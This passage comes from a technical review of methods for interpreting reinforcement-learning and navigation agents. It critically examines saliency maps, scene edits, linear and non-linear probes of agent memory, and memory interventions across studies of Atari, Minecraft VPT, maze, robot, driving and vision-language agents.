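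Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They trained agents without recurrent memory on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. In both games, the image shows the whole playing area. They made gradient maps, blur maps and object maps. An object map shows how much the network's output changes when the background colour covers an object. To edit the scenes, they used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

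In Breakout, a player can score quickly by knocking a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways, expecting the bright area to move with the tunnel, but the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. So the map depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

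This is good evidence against a general "tunnel detector", but weaker evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides and still produce uneven maps. A direct test of the claim about aiming would be to let the agent play on from each edited scene and record where the ball hits.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of where it was on a memorised route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of each change for 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, and the reset and random scores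 had the largest harmful effect. But the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. For the object saliency maps, the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies looked more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for enemies close to it. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and report no correlation, although in the blur maps all five enemies were slightly more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction, so distance probably didn't cause the weak pattern in ordinary play. The agent may still have responded to nearby enemies, because the test again measured saliency rather than whether the agent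 moved away.

### Why saliency maps are still useful

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. In Amidar, for example, the map highlighted the score, which few people would guess an agent needs to see. Editing the score confirmed that it affected play, but the map didn't show which edits would harm play the most.

Pong is a similar case. Greydanus and colleagues suspected from their maps that their agent had overfitted to its opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later found that other agents depended on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent follows the ball, so the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, and an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's. When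 the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though their maps had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

Hiding a paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, so the researchers created another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. The scene looks almost normal, but the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops in this version. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the agents used the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents that received no information about the opponent, and these could play both the original game and the one with the invisible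 opponent, so the rest of the scene contained enough information to play.

A drop in score alone is harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues point out that an agent may do badly on a changed game because the game has become harder or because the agent adapts poorly. They therefore used changes that should make games easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. About 130 people each learned one of 15 games and then played a changed version, and their scores rose in 13 of the games. Even the most robust standard agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost over half its performance in 10 of the 15.

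Blüml and colleagues take this as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. It rules out the explanation that the games became harder, but people bring years of experience with roads and cars to Freeway. An agent that has only seen moving cars may fail because stationary ones are new to it, whatever cue it normally uses. The Pong experiment is more convincing because it identifies the cue and breaks its link with the ball.

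Saliency maps also save time. If a scene contains 20 objects and each needs four edits, testing all of them takes 80 comparisons, while testing the three most salient takes 12. A few low-saliency objects are worth testing too, since a map of the current view can miss things the agent needs.

### The villager under the leaves

The Minecraft agent VPT is a useful test case because it takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, when it succeeds, but its memory holds only the last 128 frames, or about six seconds. The 250-million-parameter network first trained on 70,000 hours of videos with machine-generated labels for the players' actions, then spent over 230,000 hours of game time learning to make the pickaxe.

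Jucys and colleagues looked at which remembered frames received the most attention weight. VPT has 64 attention heads, each of which mixes the frames using its own weights. The last three or four frames always received a high weight from at least one head, as did some earlier ones, such as those from when a block broke or a message about a new tool appeared. The researchers suggest that the recent frames show what has just happened and the earlier ones indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, but they call this speculative.

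They also showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, and one head still gave a high weight to every fourth frame. Since the frames were identical, their content can't explain the pattern. In another test, they cleared the agent's memory at every step. It barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything, so it needed its memory, even though a single frame often seemed enough to work out what to do next.

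In the best-known example, Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT recognised trees by unreliable features. It attacked villagers under ordinary leaves, but they soon ran away. The researchers therefore built an artificial tree by placing leaves and logs above a villager in brown clothes, who stood in for the trunk, and used invisible blocks to keep the villager still. In about 30% of episodes, the agent killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

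In one episode, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its empty inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree. This supports the researchers' view that it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. But it did not respond to the two in exactly the same way. In a preliminary experiment, when the researchers blocked any attack that the agent gave a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree.

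The scene combines brown clothes, leaves, logs and a villager who can't move, so it doesn't show which of these the agent responded to. The researchers could find out by changing one at a time, for example by dressing the villager in blue or putting a stone pillar under the leaves.

VPT's behaviour also varies a lot between attempts. On one early attempt, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table, and it threw them away. They needed over 500 more episodes to see this again. When they placed one villager under leaves on each side, the agent went left in about half of roughly 100 episodes and right in about half, and once it turned around and walked away. They therefore preferred to compare action probabilities on recorded frames. Even then, switching off single outputs of the attention heads had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain. A scene test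 is similarly more likely to detect a cue when the agent's decision is uncertain than when it is nearly certain.

All these results come from one trained copy of VPT. Jucys and colleagues warn that another copy, trained the same way from a different random seed, might treat the villager differently.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measures how much such differences matter, using over 1,000 trained agents and over 10 million test episodes. The agents had no memory and saw the whole maze from above.

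Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from an earlier experiment in which agents learned to reach a yellow line. The experimenters then replaced that line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went to the gem, so they seemed to rely more on colour than on shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the game shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this by using small 5 × 5 mazes and redrawing the objects in pure colours.

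They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set both the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which it had trained on. A trained agent normally took about 4 steps to reach an object, while random movement took 96. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference for it.

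Most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The likely reason is that the agent receives three separate images, one each for red, green and blue light. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red image | Green image | Blue image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
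| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green image. If it uses the green image, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, it can see both objects and may choose by shape. The reverse is true for an agent that uses the red image. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of image during training.

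The data only partly support this explanation. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, those that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one image, also split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

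The three images also affect whether a control change is the same size as the change being tested. Repainting a yellow door red changes only the green image, while repainting it blue changes all three. If the agent responds more strongly to the blue door, the reason might be the bigger change to the network's input rather than the color itself.

In the same study, only one of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving around the maze efficiently. Studies with three or five training runs would almost certainly miss an agent like this. Even if a preference appears in one run out of ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Changing the scene for one agent can establish what that agent uses, but researchers need many training runs to support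 a claim about the training method.

### Vision-language navigation models

Some newer navigation models follow written instructions such as "go down the stairs and turn right". *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023) describes a test of whether they understand these instructions. An agent that understands "walk towards the couch" should be more likely to face a couch with that instruction than without it.

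*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies four recent models: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. All four have a first-person view and a memory containing a sample of earlier images. Unlike the game agents above, each starts as a general model trained on large amounts of images and text, and is then trained further for navigation. Its responses may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from what it learned while navigating.

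The researchers blurred parts of the current image and measured how far the planned path moved. They did this at 200 decision points where they had marked the regions that should matter. Of the 1% of pixels with the most effect, between 48% (NaVILA) and 66% (CorrectNav) were in the marked regions. If pixels were chosen at random, the expected percentage would equal the share of the image that the regions covered, which was at least 18% according to the CorrectNav results. The models responded to relevant things more than chance would predict, but also to much that people considered irrelevant. Some of the response to irrelevant things may be a reaction to the blur itself. Removing whole objects in the simulator, with a control removal of equal size, would help to separate the effect of the blur from the effect of what was blurred.

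Makowski and colleagues also altered the instructions. Deleting a few words had no effect on AwareVLN's path in 48% of cases, compared with 3% for NaVILA. But a model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so in another test they replaced words with their opposites. An agent may likewise infer a door missing from an image from the frame around it, whereas a door on the wrong side gives it conflicting evidence.

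Finally, they blurred the models' remembered images, starting with the oldest. They first measured changes in the planned path while keeping each model on the correct route, then let each model navigate by itself. The table shows how often each one reached its destination.

| Model | No blur | Half of memory blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| DualVLN | 49% | 44% | 22% |
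| AwareVLN | 58% | 49% | 16% |
| NaVILA | 50% | 49% | 14% |

Small differences in success rate mean little here, since DualVLN did better with 40% of its memory blurred (51%) than with none. The larger differences show that the change in one planned action does not reliably predict success over a whole journey. When the models were kept on the correct route, blurring affected AwareVLN's path less than NaVILA's, but AwareVLN's success rate fell further, by 43 percentage points compared with 36. CorrectNav's path changed substantially, yet its success rate fell least. A model that navigates by itself can recover from a wrong turn or make it worse, but it can do neither when the researcher keeps it on the route.

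## Probing memory for what is out of view

Once the maze agent has walked past the blue door, removing the door no longer changes the image the agent receives. But the agent may still remember the door. Researchers usually check this by training a probe on the agent's memory.

### Fitting the probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agent's memory contains the fact that the red box is behind it. The procedure has four steps:

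1. Define the fact precisely enough for the simulator to label every step. Here, the label could be "yes" whenever the agent has already seen the box in this episode and the box is now behind it.
2. Run the trained agent through many episodes without changing its weights. At each step, save the label, the hidden state, the image, the agent's position and heading, and the step number.
3. Set aside whole episodes for testing. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so splitting the data step by step would put near-copies of the test examples in the training set. Testing on new layouts is stricter still, as the section on randomised layouts explains.
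4. Fit the probe to the remaining episodes and score it on the ones set aside.

The simplest probe is linear. For a yes-or-no fact, it computes

p(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each memory unit, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. A linear probe misses anything that depends on combinations of units. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1 equally often, and the box is behind the agent exactly when their signs agree. The best-fitting linear probe gives every case a probability of 50%, while a small decision tree gets every case right.

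However, a more flexible probe can mislead by computing things the agent never does. If the memory holds the agent's position, its heading and the box's location, a large probe network can use them to work out whether the box is behind the agent. A linear probe is less able to do this. In many agents, the policy's last step is also a linear function of the hidden state, so the policy could use whatever a linear probe can extract.

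### Why 90% accuracy can mean little

Suppose the box is behind the agent on 120 of 1,000 test steps. A rule that always answers "no" is right 88% of the time. The table compares this rule with two probes that are both right 90% of the time.

| | "Yes" steps found (of 120) | False alarms (of 880) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Probe A | 30 | 10 | 90% | 62% |
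| Probe B | 110 | 90 | 90% | 91% |

Probe A misses three quarters of the steps where the box is behind the agent, while probe B finds nearly all of them. Balanced accuracy averages a probe's accuracy on the "yes" steps with its accuracy on the "no" steps, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50% however common that answer is.

The 20 extra correct answers might also all come from a single episode, so error bars should be calculated with episodes rather than steps as the independent units, as in the regression on the agent's turns.

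### What to compare the probe with

Even a high balanced accuracy doesn't show that the agent learned to remember the box, so the researcher should fit the same kind of probe to other inputs and compare the scores. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Input to the probe | Balanced accuracy | What could produce this score without a learned memory of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Current image | 60% | Clues still in view, such as a lamp that usually stands opposite the box |
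| Step number | 66% | The agent is more likely to have passed the box late in an episode |
| Position and heading | 72% | The box is more often in some parts of the maze than others |
| Memory of an untrained network | 75% | Any recurrent network carries some traces of earlier images forward |
| Memory of the trained agent | 91% | – |

The untrained network should have the same design as the agent and receive the same sequence of images. If a probe of its memory also scored 90%, the trained agent's memory would still contain the fact, but there would be no evidence that training put it there.

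The position baseline needs care because the agent doesn't receive its position as an input. Finding the position in the agent's memory is therefore interesting, but it doesn't show that the agent remembers the box. Position, heading and step number may also predict more together than separately. A stricter test gives one probe all three and another all three plus the agent's memory, then measures the improvement.

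### Probing agents in simulated rooms

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) followed much of this procedure in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, using a system called iSEE. They studied agents on two tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. In ObjectNav, the agent must find a named object and succeeds if the object is in view and within a metre. In PointNav, it must reach a point in the room and receives the distance and direction to that point at every step.

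Each agent had an image network, an input for the goal and a recurrent memory with 512 units. A linear layer turned the memory into action probabilities. For each task, the researchers trained two agents with reinforcement learning. One used ResNet-18, an image network trained on photographs and then frozen, and the other used a small image network that learned during the task. The researchers examined the agents after about 50 million steps.

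| Task | Image network | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | ResNet-18 | 45.8% | 0.23 |
| ObjectNav | Small | 12.4% | 0.056 |
| PointNav | ResNet-18 | 92.5% | 0.755 |
| PointNav | Small | 87.8% | 0.712 |

SPL stands for success weighted by path length. A successful episode counts as 1 if the agent took the shortest path and as 0.5 if its path was twice as long. For comparison, each of the four agents had a counterpart with a random memory network. The ResNet counterparts kept their trained image network, while the others were entirely random.

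The researchers probed the memory for five groups of facts:

- Target: its distance and direction and, in ObjectNav, whether it was visible and how much of the image it filled.
- Starting point: its distance and direction.
- Reachability: whether the agent could stand at each of 36 points around it, at three distances and in twelve directions.
- Earlier visits: whether the agent had been in this place before, whether it had also faced the same way, and whether its camera had also had the same tilt.
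- Collisions.

The probes were gradient-boosted trees, series of decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. They can therefore use combinations of memory units. The researchers fitted one probe per fact and tested it in rooms that neither the agent nor the probe had trained on. The main score was the correlation between predicted and true values.

In ObjectNav, the ResNet agent's memory predicted reachability, target information and earlier visits better than the memories of the other three networks. For the reachability of the nearest point straight ahead, the correlation was 0.45 and the AUC was 0.75, which means that the probe scores a reachable point higher than an unreachable one 75% of the time (chance is 50%). The probes predicted the agent's distance from its start little better than the random baselines did, and its direction about as well as they did.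 They also predicted collisions poorly.

Only some of these facts require memory. Reachability was easiest to predict in front of the agent and hardest behind it, which suggests that much of the information came from the current view. Probing the image network alone would have tested this, but iSEE probed only the recurrent memory. Predicting earlier visits is better evidence of memory, because a single image can't show whether the agent has been somewhere before. But revisits become more likely as an episode goes on, so a probe could partly predict them from the step number, and the study has no baseline that uses only that number.

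In PointNav, even random networks predicted reachability well in every direction. The researchers suspected that the distance and direction inputs were responsible, so they ran the networks with only one kind of input at a time. When they replaced the target's distance and direction with noise, points in view were again easier to predict than points behind the agent. When they blanked the images instead, points behind the agent became the easiest to predict. They reason that a change in the distance to the target means the agent has just moved, so the place it left must be reachable. The probe could therefore be correct about a place out of view even if the agent had no memory of what it looked like.

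### Why the researchers used human routes

iSEE collected its probe data on routes chosen by a person, not by the agents. Capable agents take similar routes each time, rarely hit anything and seldom return to the same place, so their own episodes contain few examples of the events that the researchers wanted to probe. The person explored each room thoroughly, bumped into things on purpose and went back to earlier places. The researchers made all eight networks follow these routes, which gave them about 28,000 examples for fitting the probes and 20,000 for testing.

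This also makes the comparison with random networks fairer. If a random network chose its own actions, it might never leave one corner of the room, and its memory would then differ from a trained agent's partly because it had seen less.

But the human routes may distort the results. They give the agent's memory sequences of images that its own policy would rarely produce, so the memory may track them badly or store things that never matter when the agent is in control. The routes also change how common each fact is and which facts occur together. For example, an ObjectNav agent normally stops when it reaches the target, while a person exploring the room carries on past it. The scores therefore describe what the network stores on human routes. Probing the agent on its own routes as well would show how much this matters, at least for facts that vary enough on those routes.

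### Finding and removing key units

Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which memory units a probe relied on. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the probe's prediction when that unit is added, over every possible order of adding the units. Suppose a probe gives a 50% probability that the target is visible with no units, 70% with unit A, 60% with unit B, and 90% with both. Adding A raises the prediction by 20 points if A comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so A's Shapley value is 25 points. The same calculation gives 15 points for B.

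For most facts, a few units accounted for most of the prediction. In the ResNet ObjectNav agent, unit 10 tended to be high when the target was visible, and unit 402 tended to be high when something blocked the way ahead. These findings explain the probe's predictions but not the agent's actions, so the researchers removed units by fixing each at its average value and then let the agent navigate by itself.

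In ObjectNav, removing the ten units most relevant to target visibility lowered success weighted by path length (SPL) much more than removing 50 random units. Removing more of these units also began to lower the success rate. Removing reachability units lowered SPL less and raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more.

The PointNav results show how a successful probe can mislead. The probes could predict an agent's distance from its starting point in the trained agents but not in the random networks. When the researchers removed the 50 units most relevant to this prediction, the agent with the small image network almost never reached its goal. But the most relevant unit hardly changed during episodes, and six of the 50 were also among the units most relevant to the target's distance. Removing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance. The agent needed information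 about the target, and the probe had probably used the same information to estimate the distance from the start, so the results don't show that the agent navigates by keeping track of that distance.

The researchers also removed units that weren't relevant to any of the facts the probes had found in the memory.

| Irrelevant units removed | ObjectNav success | ObjectNav SPL | PointNav success | PointNav SPL |
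|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.227 | 87.9% | 0.714 |
| 25% | 44.5% | 0.225 | 86.5% | 0.659 |
| 50% | 41.9% | 0.204 | 57.8% | 0.314 |

Removing half of these units badly damaged the PointNav agent, so they must have held something useful that the researchers hadn't thought to probe for. Probing can only find the facts that someone tests for, so it may not reveal everything in an agent's memory.

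### Decoding position after a jump

An agent's position is useful to probe because a single first-person image could often come from several places. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents with a first-person view in 3D mazes. Each time an agent reached the goal, it reappeared somewhere else at random and had to find its way back. The researchers fitted a linear probe to estimate the probability that the agent was in each square of the maze (50 squares in the small mazes).

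In their example, the probe's prediction of the agent's position is uncertain at first but becomes nearly certain after the agent has seen more of the maze. They measured this uncertainty as entropy. If all 50 squares are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. If one square has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, it is about 1.0 bit. The entropy rose sharply each time the agent reappeared and then fell again as it moved around. One would expect this if the memory combined evidence from several images, since the old position is useless after a jump. However, the entropy measures the probe's uncertainty, which may differ from the agent's. The agent might start acting as if it knew its position before or after a linear probe can decode it.

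For the best agent of each type, the table shows the average game score and how often the probe predicted the right square. The probe for the memoryless agent used that agent's image features. The advanced agent had two recurrent layers, received its own speed and previous action as inputs, and learned to predict distances in the scene.

| Maze | Memoryless | Simple recurrent | Advanced recurrent |
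|---|---|---|---|
| Small, goal always in the same place | 64.3% (score 84) | 88.6% (110) | 95.4% (122) |
| Small, goal moves between episodes | 51.8% (64) | 51.1% (66) | 85.5% (91) |
| I-shaped maze | 42.2% (102) | 87.8% (203) | 62.3% (269) |

The memoryless agent is a much better baseline than random guessing, which would be right 2% of the time with 50 squares. Its 64.3% accuracy shows how much can be inferred from the current image alone in a maze whose walls never change. Compared with that baseline, the simple recurrent agent's memory added about 24 percentage points in the first maze and nothing in the second. The comparison is approximate because the agents were trained separately and may have learned different image features.

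In the I-shaped maze, position was harder to decode from the highest-scoring agent than from the simple recurrent agent. The goal was in one of four arms, and an agent could reach diagonally opposite arms with the same sequence of moves. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring agent didn't need to tell apart positions that called for the same actions. They found some support for this in a similar agent. Activity in its second recurrent layer formed two main clusters for the four goal locations, while activity in the simple recurrent agent formed four. They think the first recurrent layer supplied the missing information about the goal. If so, a probe of the second layer alone would underestimate what the agent remembered.

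### Measuring information about the belief

An ideal memory would contain the full belief, not just a best guess. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how close recurrent agents come to this using mutual information. For discrete quantities, this is

I(h; b) = H(b) − H(b | h)

where H(b) is the uncertainty about the belief b before looking at the hidden state h, and H(b | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a memory records perfectly which of two equally likely corridors the agent came from, it has 1 bit of information about the corridor. If the record is right 90% of the time, it has 0.53 bits.

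To estimate the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, the researchers trained another neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The method can detect non-linear relationships, but it doesn't show whether the agent's policy can use them. Because the agents received simple signals instead of first-person images, the researchers could calculate or approximate the correct belief.

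In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, both reward and mutual information rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No agent with less than 5 bits of mutual information earned the maximum reward. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of 6.67, the log₂ of the number of non-terminal states (102).

A high total can be misleading because most of the 6.67 bits are about position. The 102 states consist of 51 positions, each with the treasure on one side or the other, so position accounts for 5.67 bits and the remembered cue for only 1. An agent that always walks straight down the corridor can work out its position by counting steps. It could therefore have 5.67 bits, which is above the 5-bit mark, and still have to guess at the junction because it had forgotten the cue. Measuring information about the cue separately would avoid this problem.

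In another experiment, the researchers added variables that changed at random and had no effect on the task. During training, the memory's information about these variables fell, while its information about the relevant ones rose. This is good evidence that training affects what the memory keeps. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because they were so unpredictable. Amounts of information about different variables are therefore hard to compare, and it is more useful to measure how each amount changes during training.

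Lambrechts and colleagues also tested the agents' memories while some or all of the actions were random. The memories still gained information about the belief during training, but they held less of it the more random the actions were. This suggests that probing on unfamiliar routes, as iSEE did, may underestimate what an agent stores when it chooses its own actions.

### Real robots and simulated driving

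In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), Janny, Poirier and colleagues probed an agent that controls a real robot. They trained it with reinforcement learning in simulation and ran 262 episodes in a real building. The agent has a recurrent memory and receives camera images, distances to nearby obstacles and two estimates of its position. When they altered one input at a time, they found that the agent's success depended mostly on the obstacle distances and the position estimate from the wheels, and much less on the camera images.

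One probe predicted a map of free and blocked space in a 3 × 3 metre square around the robot. After training in other simulated buildings, it predicted the layout of the test building well, even around doors and glass walls. But it made large errors in areas that the distance sensors couldn't cover, where memory would matter most.

Other probes predicted the robot's position up to about six seconds ahead. A linear probe of the memory had an average error of 0.77 metres, which fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and one action. Janny and colleagues take the low errors as evidence that the memory contains a short-term plan. But the extra action is the one the robot takes just before the moment being predicted, so for predictions several steps ahead, the probe receives information from the future. As with ForageWorld, the 0.77-metre error also needs comparing with the error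 of a forecast based only on the robot's current motion.

The researchers also erased the robot's memory at regular intervals. The success rate fell from 100% in the standard setup to 85% when they did this every 30 seconds, 80% every 10 seconds and 75% every 3 seconds. With at most 20 episodes per setting, the difference between 85% and 75% is two episodes at most. In a larger set of 80 real runs, the standard agent succeeded 92.5% of the time, so the true effect of erasing the memory may be smaller. The standard setup also erases the memory, but only once, when the robot comes within two metres of the goal. Without this, the success rate was only 40%, because the robot tended to stop too early.

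Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used linear probes on driving policies' activations to predict where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The policies received a list of nearby vehicles and road features instead of images. The policy trained with reinforcement learning received only the current moment's information, so its results concern prediction rather than memory. The study is still useful here because it fitted the same probes to the raw inputs for comparison. The probes predicted better from the activations than from the raw inputs, but for the policy trained to imitate human drivers, the improvement was larger when the other vehicle was going straight than when it was turning.

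The probes clearly showed the nearby vehicle only in the last second before a collision. The researchers conclude that the policies recognised the danger too late. That may be true, but the sample includes only collisions, so it leaves out any case where a policy predicted a vehicle's path early and avoided a collision. Comparing these collisions with near misses would help test this conclusion.

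Jeon and colleagues also changed what the policy predicted about another vehicle by adding the probe's weights for a chosen future position to that vehicle's activations. The predicted plan for the policy's own car then changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it connects the prediction about the other vehicle to the plan for the policy's own car. However, they used another probe to read the new plan, so the result doesn't show that the car would have driven differently.

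### Information that a model doesn't use

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) probed a three-billion-parameter vision-language model at 11 points during reinforcement learning. The model has a vision encoder followed by 36 language layers. They trained it separately on four tasks, only one of which had a first-person view. In that task, the probe had to identify the object directly in front of the agent. Every probe concerned a single image, so the study tests how the model uses what it sees but doesn't test its memory.

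In FrozenLake, an overhead grid game, the probes predicted the number of holes in the ice. The nine possible answers were equally common, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Probe accuracy for the vision encoder stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training, while accuracy for a middle language layer rose from 81% to a peak of 93%. The first-person task showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improved how the language layers used visual information, although they note that the encoder may have changed in ways the probe couldn't detect.

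The language layers receive the image only through the vision encoder, so the encoder's output must contain at least as much information about the holes as they do. The encoder scored lower because that information was harder for the probe to extract. Since a probe's score depends partly on how easily it can extract the information, comparing scores between layers is risky.

Before reinforcement learning, the middle layer's probe counted the holes correctly 81% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 29% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled images. Even so, information that the probe could extract was clearly not reaching the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues increased the later layers' attention to the image, without any further training, the model's accuracy rose to 34%. Increasing attention to the text instead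 lowered it to 23%.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe can be just as misleading. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that received exact measurements, including the positions of the goal and nearby obstacles. They then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations from a camera image and a written instruction, such as "Navigate to the chair". The teacher's final layers turned the student's output into wheel speeds. The student was built on the assumption that the target is in view, so it isn't a test of memory either.

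The researchers fitted and tested linear probes on 53,556 states from 215 episodes, using separate episodes for each. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the goal's position and distance, probes on the teacher's activations scored 1.000, while probes on the student's scored close to zero. The probe results alone suggest that the student did not represent where the goal was.

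Yet the student reached the goal in 90.4% of episodes in the room where it was trained and 80.5% in a new one. When the researchers passed the student's and teacher's activations through the same final layers, the two steered in the same direction 84.3% of the time. This figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, and Subedi and colleagues don't report how often the teacher steered each way. If the teacher steered left 80% of the time, a student that always steered left would agree with it almost as often. But a student that always did the same thing would show no correlation with the teacher's wheel speeds, and the actual correlations were 0.56 and 0.60. Together with the success rates, these correlations are good evidence that the student's activations contained useful information about where to go.

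The probes might have failed to find the goal's distance for at least two reasons. The final layers are non-linear, so they can use combinations of units that a linear probe can't. Training also rewarded the student for matching the teacher's actions, which doesn't require a precise record of the distance. A non-linear probe for distance would test the first explanation, and a linear probe for the teacher's steering direction would help test the second.

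The teacher's perfect score rules out some simpler explanations, such as faulty labels or too little data. Researchers who probe an agent's memory could include a similar check by training a second agent to report the fact they are looking for and then probing its memory in the same way. If the probe works on the second agent but not on the first, the first probably doesn't store the fact in the same accessible form. It may store the fact in another form, or store only the action that the fact calls for.

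## Altering memory to test whether its contents are used

Suppose a probe can predict from the maze agent's memory whether the agent passed the blue door. To find out whether the agent uses that information, a researcher has to change the memory and check whether the agent turns a different way at the junction.

### Why readable information can go unused

A policy uses only some of what the memory contains. Suppose the memory has two units, m₁ and m₂, and the logit for turning left is 2m₁ + 0m₂. If m₂ is 1 when the agent has passed a blue door and 0 when it hasn't, a probe can recover this fact perfectly from m₂, but changing m₂ has no effect on the turn.

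As with behavioural tests, the researcher should change the memory at the junction rather than in the corridor, where the agent would walk forward whatever its memory contained.

Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied a case where the unused information would have helped. They tested three language models adapted to steer a simulated robot that follows a moving target. The models receive first-person video, including earlier frames, and a written description of the target. In one test, a sudden bump turns the robot until the target is out of view, and only the shift in the scene shows which way to turn back.

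Linear probes could decode the direction of rotation from the models' activations. A script that was given this direction and could make only the moves available to the models found the target again more often than a script that guessed. Yet the models turned back only slightly more often than chance.

To measure how much the decoded direction affected the turn, the researchers rendered each rotation again in mirror image, leaving all earlier frames the same. They then copied activations from the mirrored run into the original one. If mirroring changes the turn by D in one event and the copied activations change it by Δ, those activations carry this share of the effect:

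M = Σ sign(D) × Δ ÷ Σ |D|

Suppose mirroring changes the turn by 10 degrees in one event and −6 in another, while copying one component changes it by 0.3 and −0.1. Ignoring sign, the changes total 16 and 0.4 degrees, so that component carries 2.5% of the effect. In the experiment, copying the whole state from which a model chooses its action carried as much as 73% to 100% of the effect, but copying only the decoded direction carried less than 3% at every layer. Zlotnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the models might still use the rotation in a form that a linear probe misses.

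They also trained one of the models further and taught some versions to state, before choosing an action, which way they had turned and where the target was. Swapping "left" and "right" in these statements reversed the model's first turn in 68% to 84% of events. The decoded direction still accounted for less than 1% of the effect, so the training had given the information a new way to affect the action, through the text.

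### Four ways to alter a memory

| Change | What it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove some units | Whether the agent needs them | Remove equally many random units |
| Limit memory to the last k steps | How far back useful information goes | Train another agent with the same limit |
| Transplant a memory | Whether its contents are enough to change behaviour | Transplant an empty memory, an untrained network's memory and a memory from another maze |
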